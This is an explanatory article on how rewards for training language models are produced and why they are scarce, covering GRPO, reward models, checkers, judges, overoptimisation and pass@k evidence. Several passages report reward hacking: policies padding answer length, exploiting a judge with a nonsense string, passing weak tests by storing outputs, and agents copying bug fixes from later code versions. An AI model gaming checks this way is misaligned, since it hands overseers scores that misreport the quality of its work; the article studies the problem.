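# The reward-signal bottleneck in training language models, and rubrics and self-play as remedies

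## How a language model learns from a reward

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate existing text, then improve it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a scoring procedure scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. These scores are the reward signal. Many researchers think progress is now limited by a shortage of scores that are cheap to produce and hard to game. Two proposed ways to produce more are rubrics, which are written checklists that a second model applies to an answer, and self-play, in which a model creates its own tasks or opponents.

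Pre-training comes first. The model processes trillions of tokens of text, and the training software keeps adjusting its parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that it predicts each next token better. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, gives 5.9 trillion tokens for the first stage of its smaller model. A good predictor of web pages is still a poor assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. The Olmo team's reasoning models went through three more stages: imitation of worked examples, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning.

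### One training step, with numbers

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the language model being trained, and a rollout is one complete answer or sequence of actions sampled from it. Rollouts on the same prompt differ because the policy picks each token partly by chance. In one training step, the software samples several rollouts for a prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make the higher-scoring rollouts more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. Users don't see these rollouts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes them as measurements of how uncertain the model currently is about the prompt.

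A score means little until there is something to compare it with. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others on the same prompt. Each rollout gets an "advantage":

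advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem four times, and a program marks the first answer right and the other three wrong. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The rewards differ from the mean by 0.75 once and by −0.25 three times; the squares of those differences average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.43. Division then gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Here is the same arithmetic for every kind of group of four:

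| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

In this basic form of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If the one correct solution contains a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely too, because the calculation doesn't identify the step that made the answer right. The scale of the rewards doesn't affect the advantages. Rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one give exactly the advantages in the table, because only the differences within the group count, and the division rescales those.

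The last two rows matter most for the argument about scarce rewards because all four rewards are equal. Each reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. It can't learn what to avoid from four failures because the group contains no better attempt to compare them with. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update on a prompt, ignoring the usual limits on step size, is a push away from the wrong answers and towards the right ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.43 for one success in four, and zero when the answers are all right or all wrong.

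Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, this probability is under 1% on a problem the policy solves half the time and 66% on one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that the policy would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight. A stronger or weaker policy would give a different figure on the same problems.

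Trainers can work around this by drawing more samples, which takes more compute. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Added last to a series of other changes, this raised the trained model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting both a success and a failure on one prompt takes an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 samples, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. That is 3 samples for an even chance and about 100 when one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The number also rises as success becomes nearly certain. During DAPO's training, the share of prompts that the policy answered correctly every time kept rising, so a fixed set of problems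 becomes less useful as the policy improves.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. With sixteen rollouts and a single success, the successful one gets an advantage of 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it. Critics object that the division biases training towards problems the policy almost always or almost never solves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, counters that without the division, hard questions with a few correct answers get less weight, and those may be the ones most worth learning from. Under either rule, a group whose rollouts all receive the same reward contributes nothing.

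### Where the rewards come from

GRPO works the same way whatever produces the number. Three sources are usual, and each has its own weakness.

The oldest of them in this setting is a reward model, a network that developers fit to human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Training against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. They split each ranking into pairs and fitted a network that gives every answer a single score. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a labeller will prefer. Equal scores mean even odds, and a difference of one point means a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer. The network then replaces the labellers and can score as many rollouts as the training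 needs. Labellers preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and no such training.

A reward model is only a fairly rough estimate of human preferences. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of the labellers it had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of other labellers about 70% of the time. The policy also keeps changing during training and may come to write answers unlike any in the original comparisons, so the DeepSeekMath team retrained its reward model as training went on. Ouyang and colleagues limited this drift by subtracting a penalty from the reward, which increased as the policy's output moved further from the starting model's.

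A checker avoids the estimate. It is a program that compares an answer with a known solution, runs a test suite on it or checks a formal proof. *Tülu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and its reward is a fixed positive amount if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call RLVR the method of choice for drawing out reasoning ability.

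A checker has limited coverage because it works only on tasks where a program can recognise success. Even in mathematics, some answers are hard for a program to check. DAPO found competition answers in so many formats that no set of rules would read them all reliably, so it used a language model to rewrite the questions to have whole-number answers. For example, where the original answer was (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

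A judge is a language model that grades another model's output. (Many papers call it a verifier, which is easy to confuse with a checker.) In the simplest arrangement, the judge reads one answer and gives it a single overall mark, say from 1 to 5. It can grade answers on any subject that one can describe in a prompt, without anyone having to collect new human comparisons. But Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several weaknesses: judges tend to favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves, they grade poorly on problems they could not solve, and some give mostly 3s on a five-point scale.

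GRPO makes bunched scores more of a problem. If four rollouts all receive a 3, the policy learns nothing from them, even if one is plainly better. If the judge arbitrarily gives one of them a 4, the rewards 4, 3, 3, 3 produce advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as for a mathematics problem solved once in four tries, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### When the score rises and the answer does not improve

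All three sources supply a proxy reward, which is the score that training maximises in place of the quality it stands for. Similarly, a call centre might pay its staff by the number of calls they close. Closed calls are a fair sign of solved problems until pay depends on them, and then some staff learn to hang up on difficult callers. In training, raising the proxy reward without raising the quality it stands for is called reward hacking. The model doesn't need to intend to cheat, because the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely regardless of why they scored well.

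Answer length is the best-studied example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, Llama-7B, against reward models for three kinds of task. On long answers to general questions, the average length grew from 100 tokens to 230. The researchers then grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. These increases accounted for only 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from moving to longer answers. The share was 27% for conversation and 53% for technical questions. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated raters preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward.

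Some of this may be real improvement. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour more detailed answers, which tend to be longer. The simulated raters were language models and may share this preference. The policy that Singhal and colleagues trained on length alone also did better than picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model, even though its answers were shorter on average. The training must therefore have changed something besides length. Still, the experiment shows that, at least on the general questions, the reward model had learned little beyond favouring longer answers.

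OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a small flaw in a reward had widespread effects. The company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but no evaluation score dropped to signal the problem. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers that mentioned one of the creatures higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers without the setting, which OpenAI thinks happened partly because the model's own rollouts were reused as examples for later training.

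### Three requests

Which rewards are available depends on what the user asks for.

For a competition problem whose answer is a whole number, a checker compares the final answer with the known one, which takes very little computation and leaves little room for dispute. Because it checks only the final answer, a rollout that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning earns the same reward as one that reasons correctly. For a request to fix a bug in a program, the checker is a test suite, which runs the corrected code and reports whether it behaves as expected. Passing the tests is an imperfect proxy for correctness, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns of solutions that exploit weak tests. If the tests for a sorting function use only three particular lists, code that stores the sorted versions and returns them will pass but fail on other lists.

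The last request comes from a patient who has had a tight feeling in the chest for two days and asks whether to worry. No program can test the reply. A developer could use a reward model, but the people whose comparisons shaped it may have preferred the more soothing answer, and most probably could not tell whether the medical advice was sound. A judge could mark the reply out of ten, within the limits of its own medical knowledge. In HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for testing models, physicians write criteria for each conversation, and a judge decides whether the reply meets them. Plesner and colleagues used such criteria as the reward in training and tried a range of judges. Several inexpensive judges worked well, but their smallest policy, trained with one of the weakest, ended up scoring well below its level before training.

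## The case that the reward signal limits progress

The competition problem, the bug fix and the patient's question differ in how easily anyone can check the reply. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Many tasks take much less work to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in but only moments to check. People can also widen this gap through preparation. An answer key makes a hard mathematics problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests lets a programmer check code without reading it line by line.

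Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. Here they are applied to a competition problem with a known whole-number answer and to an essay on, say, the causes of a war:

| Property | The maths problem | The essay |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Yes | Only partly; good historians would rank the same essays differently |
| Speed: a check takes seconds | Yes, a program compares two numbers | No; checking the facts can take longer than writing the essay |
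| Scale: one can check many solutions at once | Yes | Not with human markers; a judge can do it, less reliably |
| Low noise: the check tracks quality closely | Mostly; faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right number | No; length and fluency influence the mark |
| Continuous reward: one can rank many solutions to the same problem | No, an answer is right or wrong | Yes in form, but the marks tend to bunch together |

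The maths problem lacks only the last property. Wei suggests compensating by averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems. That average can be used to rank two models, but not to rank eight wrong rollouts on one problem, so the policy still learns nothing from them. Wei also gives no unit for verifiability, so nobody can test his claim that ease of training is proportional to it, and the claim is better read as a rule of thumb.

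### The argument in steps

Wei's rule concerns single tasks. The wider claim, that a shortage of good rewards is holding language models back, needs more steps. At its strongest it runs like this:

1. Reinforcement learning teaches a policy only what its rewards distinguish.
2. Each reward carries little information, so training uses up scored rollouts in very large numbers.
3. When a model estimates the reward, the estimate stops tracking quality once the policy has trained against it for long enough.
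4. Rewards from checkers hold up better, but they exist for a minority of tasks, and people have to build them.
5. Skill gained on tasks with good rewards carries over only partly to tasks without them.
6. Developers can buy more computation more easily than they can obtain more good rewards.

If all six steps hold, the supply of rewards that are easy to produce, plentiful and hard to game determines how far reinforcement learning can take a model on a given kind of task, and extra computation can't make up for a shortage of them. The first step follows from the arithmetic of GRPO, although experiments with random or wrong rewards complicate it. The other five steps need evidence.

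### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, gave the best-known informal version of the information argument in October 2025. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that reinforcement learning amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". He objects that training applies one verdict on the final answer to everything the model wrote along the way, whereas a person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had gone well.

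Information theory gives a figure for how little the verdict contains. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded yields on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information per rollout on average, and it reaches that maximum when the policy succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% the average is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08, because an expected failure provides almost no information. A policy that succeeds once in a hundred tries therefore needs about twelve rollouts to gain one bit.

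Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can learn per token in pre-training and in reinforcement learning. In pre-training, each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can provide at most about 16 bits, and Ord estimates about 3 bits once the model predicts well. In reinforcement learning, a rollout of 10,000 tokens provides at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. The gap widens as tasks get longer. If an agent produces a million tokens before anyone knows whether it succeeded, the maximum falls to a millionth of a bit per token.

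Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less. A reward scheme that gave partial credit could carry more than 1 bit. Much of what a model learns in pre-training is also nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

A blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), takes this last point much further. Reinforcement learning often produces clear gains within ten training steps, while pre-training achieves almost nothing in that time. The post suggests this is because the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task, but most of the bits in pre-training concern predicting incidental words. If only the quantity of bits mattered, the best method would be to train the policy to imitate its own successful rollouts token by token. According to the post, this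 works less well than reinforcement learning. The post reports no experiments of its own, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

A small number of well-aimed bits can adjust a model that is already close to doing the task, but they can't teach it a language from nothing. That is why developers first train a model on text resembling the work they want, a stage known as mid-training, until it succeeds often enough for rewards to be informative. Better rewards could reduce the shortage of bits, and so could a starting model that succeeds more often.

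Ord suggests that reinforcement learning can succeed on so little information because it gives models depth in the areas they train on and little elsewhere. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at individual Atari games, yet training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specially chosen. If Ord is right, a developer needs separate rewards for each area in which the model should improve, and extra mathematics problems don't help with medicine. The strength of the fifth step depends on this hypothesis.

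### Training too hard against an estimate

When checkers are scarce, the obvious response is to have a model estimate the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

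The gold score rose, levelled off and fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score's change from its starting value:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the distance the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. α sets how quickly the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.5. The gold score then peaks at a distance of about 2.7, where the gain is 1.36. The gain falls to 0.98 at a distance of 5 and to zero at 7.4. If β is 0.25 instead, the peak is at a distance of about 20, where the gain is 5.0. In the experiments, larger reward models behaved like a smaller β. The gold score climbed just as quickly at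 first but started to decline later.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any parameters. For this method, the formula is R(d) = d(α − βd). They chose it using data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000, which is a more demanding test than fitting a curve to existing data.

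The researchers also found that a reward model's performance depended on the supply of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, a reward model of any size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't improve the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

They found no clean formula for the effect of data, however, and that gap stayed open until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

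√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. More comparisons raise the limit, but very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by about 41%. Doubling the possible gain would require going from a thousand to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained between 97% and 99% of the variation.

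If it holds in practice, this is the strongest quantitative support for the third step, because the upper bound applies to every way of using the comparisons. But the proof assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, without any information about which answers are good, so the bound doesn't cover developers who collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers. Both studies also used a model in place of human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but it too used a language model, GPT-4, to judge the answers.

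A judge prompted to grade answers can have the same problem, sometimes in stranger forms. Karpathy told Patel about a training run in which the reward from a judge suddenly jumped to its maximum, as if the policy could solve every math problem. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge gave this string full marks because its training data had contained nothing similar. A developer can add the string to that data with a score of zero, but Karpathy expects the new judge to have other weak points. He thinks developers can train against a judge for perhaps 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. He gave no data for those numbers, and Plesner and colleagues' success with several inexpensive judges suggests that his limit is too pessimistic as a general rule.

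### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A more accurate reward model makes reward hacking less likely, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy alone is not enough. Accuracy here means the share of pairs of answers that the reward model puts in the right order. Suppose a reward model gives four answers, from worst to best, scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. The order is perfect, but the scores are so close that training only weakly pushes the policy towards the best answer over the worst. This reward model has low reward variance, which is the spread of its scores over the answers that the policy is likely to write.

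Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, that minimum time rises tenfold. In a simplified setting, where every possible answer has its own adjustable probability, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair of answers in the wrong order. The inaccurate model can be faster if it gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others.

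To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against several reward models on the same scale, with another reward model as the ground truth. One had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Another ordered only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63, and it raised the true reward considerably faster. Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. During the first couple of passes, some of the imperfect reward models did better than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, though, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models, and it could fall.

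It is less clear how far this applies to GRPO, because most of these runs used RLOO, a related method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO's division would turn rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 into well-separated advantages, but it would also magnify random errors, so it helps only if the reward model's small differences are reliable.

Razin and colleagues also found that reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When they tried four public reward models on several language models, the best choice differed from one language model to the next. A developer therefore can't assume that one reward model will serve equally well for every later policy, which makes the shortage worse.

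### The ceiling set by human judgement

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, and his former student David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, object more broadly to rewards based on human judgement in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025, described in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*). Such rewards depend on a person's rating of a proposed answer or action before anyone has seen its consequences. A policy trained on them can't get credit for a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate, so their judgement limits what it can learn. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions in its environment.

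Games provide the best evidence for the view that the reward signal limits progress. The rules of Go determine who has won, regardless of what anyone thinks of the moves, and Ord points out that systems trained on such rewards improved past the human range without visibly slowing down.

People can often recognise work that they couldn't have produced. Someone who could never compose a symphony can still tell a good one from a bad one. Rewards from human judgement should therefore stop helping only when raters can no longer tell which of two answers is better, and this may be well beyond what the raters could write themselves. The drawback of rewards based on consequences is delay. A patient's health five years later is a better measure of medical advice than a rater's opinion, but no developer can wait five years for a training step.

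### What it costs to build more

Developers who want more rewards from checkers have to build more checkers. For a 2026 article in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the companies that supply them. These companies sell environments in which an agent can act, such as a working copy of a shopping site or a spreadsheet program, and tasks, each consisting of an instruction and a grader. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack costs around $300,000. Laboratories had moved from mathematics and code towards office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

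Those sums are large for a training example but small for a leading laboratory. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, while projections put OpenAI's spending on research computing for 2026 at around $19 billion. According to the interviewees, the difficulty is adding tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said this was the only thing keeping his company's revenue from growing. Experts are fairly easy to find, but it is harder to manage them, make sure they aren't having a language model do the work, and catch graders that accept cheating. In one kind of cheating, an agent that should fix a bug looks through later versions of the code and copies the fix.

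A task also has to be of the right difficulty, and it becomes too easy as the policy improves. Several interviewees wanted the policy to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at the start. At 2%, a group of eight rollouts contains a success only 15% of the time, and even a group of 64 contains none about a quarter of the time. Once the success rate reaches about 70%, a developer may drop the task and look for a harder one.

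Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that spending too little on tasks is a false economy. The company expects a single attempt at a task to use half a million tokens soon, which would cost $7.50 at $15 per million tokens. With 64 attempts per task, a training run would cost $480 per task, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The result also depends heavily on the assumed price of an attempt. At $1 per attempt, the five-run total would be $320.

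There are also much cheaper ways to produce environments. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a cost of about $4 per environment for AutoEnv, which uses language models to write the code. That figure doesn't measure how many of the graders are sound, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many environments in circulation were buggy imitations of websites and useless for training. The interviews support the sixth step, but the people who say the most about the shortage often sell products meant to fix it.

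### Have the checkable tasks fallen first?

Based on his rule, Wei expected AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem with all five properties. He also expected models to become much stronger on checkable tasks than on others. Results on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, look like striking support for this second prediction. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the set too easy to remain useful.

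The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's June 2026 correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. Wrong answer keys may have lowered the earlier scores a little, but they can't explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

The result fits the claim that checkable rewards drive progress, but other explanations fit it equally well. Over the same fourteen months, developers also spent more on computation, built stronger starting models, let models work for longer on each problem and put particular effort into mathematics. Wei also observes that nearly every popular benchmark of the past ten years has his first four properties, because a test without them struggles to become popular. Progress on tasks that are hard to check may therefore have been just as fast without leaving a comparable series of scores.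 A fair comparison would need one task that is easy to check and one that is hard to check, with similar effort behind both and equally reliable measurements of progress. The last condition is very hard to meet for a task that is hard to check.

Language models have made fast gains without an automatic checker. Ouyang and colleagues used human comparisons to improve general helpfulness, which no program can mark. Models later succeeded at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where examiners read contestants' full written proofs. *Rethinking Verifiability*, an essay on what makes problems checkable, suggests that OpenAI and DeepMind probably trained for it by having a model compare proofs with ones written by experts, though it doesn't cite confirmation from either company. If so, progress still depended on the supply of rewards, which people had increased by writing reference solutions.

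Programming requires both skills that the reward covers and skills that it leaves out. Models have improved greatly at making tests pass, which the reward covers. But a researcher told Barber and Denain that many different solutions will pass the same tests, and that some of them involve better engineering decisions, which the tests don't measure.

### When checking is harder than producing

Wei's rule depends on tasks being easier to check than to do, but he gives several examples of tasks that aren't. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

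In a more extreme case from computer science, producing an example is easy but a general check is impossible. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will stop.

The usual answer is that a checker doesn't have to settle every case. It can accept programs that obviously stop, or that come with a proof that they do, and reject the rest. The same approach works for rewards, though it marks down some good but unusual answers. It is safe only if the checker is never wrong when it accepts. Reinforcement learning amplifies any such mistake, because a rollout that wrongly gets a high score becomes more likely in the next round. "Dhdhdhdh" got through this way. Security reviewers face a similar problem. They can quickly confirm a hole in a program once someone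 points it out, but to confirm that there are no holes, they have to consider everything an attacker might try.

*Rethinking Verifiability* points out that even in mathematics, the standard example of a checkable subject, a competition problem is easy to mark only with the answer key. Without the key, checking a bare answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. The ease that Wei describes depends on someone having already solved the problem and recorded the answer.

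Tasks that are hard to check strengthen the argument that good rewards are scarce, since there would be no shortage if checking were always easy. They also weaken the hope that a capable model can always grade what another model writes. Essays and medical advice have no answer key, so a judge needs some other source for the standards it applies.

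## The case that something other than the reward limits progress

Some researchers argue that training on competition problems doesn't keep producing new abilities, even though these problems, unlike essays, have answer keys that can supply a reward. If they are right, a shortage of rewards isn't the only limit. In their view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to do what it could already do, so pre-training limits what it can achieve. Others think the limit is exploration, because a policy can't learn from a good answer until it happens to write one. Compute may matter too, since a policy with even a small chance of success will succeed given enough rollouts. If any of these explanations is right, a better reward would not help much by itself.

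### Counting success over many attempts

The main evidence for a ceiling in the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, uses a measure called pass@k. This is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Sampling exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers sample a larger number n, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

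where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are right. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten and 56 ways to pick three of the eight wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53, while pass@1 is 0.20.

A trained model can beat its base model at k = 1 but lose to it at large k. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after training it solves A in 90% and never solves B. Training has raised average pass@1 from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

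Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and generally went ahead. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. The researchers also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested the policy on 821 others (all figures are percentages):

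| Qwen2.5-7B | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems. Meanwhile, the number of test problems that the policy could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 36.

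Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, the American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the solutions to the hardest AIME problems by hand. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could assess, and the trained model for four of six. Results followed the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass a whole test suite.

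The evidence that training narrows a model's abilities is weaker than the evidence that it fails to widen them. In the team's comparison of six training algorithms on MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, every trained policy had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, by between one and six problems. Even if the base model sets a ceiling, these policies were far below it. Their pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, although the answers were checkable. The training turned occasional successes into reliable ones less effectively than it might have, and neither missing ability nor a poor reward explains the gap well.

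Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did raise the curve. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed well above its base model as k increased. Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rarely does this because there are so many possible texts. A policy that moves far from the pre-trained model mostly produces nonsense, which gets no reward, so training keeps the policy close to where it started. A teacher's solutions introduce patterns that the model would almost never have sampled.

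### The reply from longer training

*ProRL* (2025) gives the opposite answer. NVIDIA's researchers trained a small model for much longer on a wide mix of tasks, used a KL penalty to limit its drift from a reference model, and periodically reset that reference model. They reported that the trained model beat its base model across many values of k, including on problems the base model never solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on tasks in a planned order.

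Training duration alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since pass@256 kept falling as training continued in Yue and colleagues' run. The KL penalty is also an unlikely explanation, because adding one to their setup lowered pass@128. Raising rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 helped a little, but the base model still scored higher at large k. The variety of tasks is a more promising explanation. If it is the right one, ProRL supports the view that the reward signal limits progress after all, because each new kind of task needs its own checker.

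A base model may also be able to solve a problem even if it fails every attempt. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries on average, it has about a 90% chance of failing all of 1,024 tries. Training it to solve the problem routinely arguably adds no new ability, but a user who would never sample 10,000 answers would see the problem go from unsolvable to solved.

### Gains from random rewards

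Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the checker with rewards unrelated to correctness. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1 points it gained from true rewards. Rewards for wrong answers, or only for the right format, also produced large gains in the Qwen2.5-Math family, but Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or nothing.

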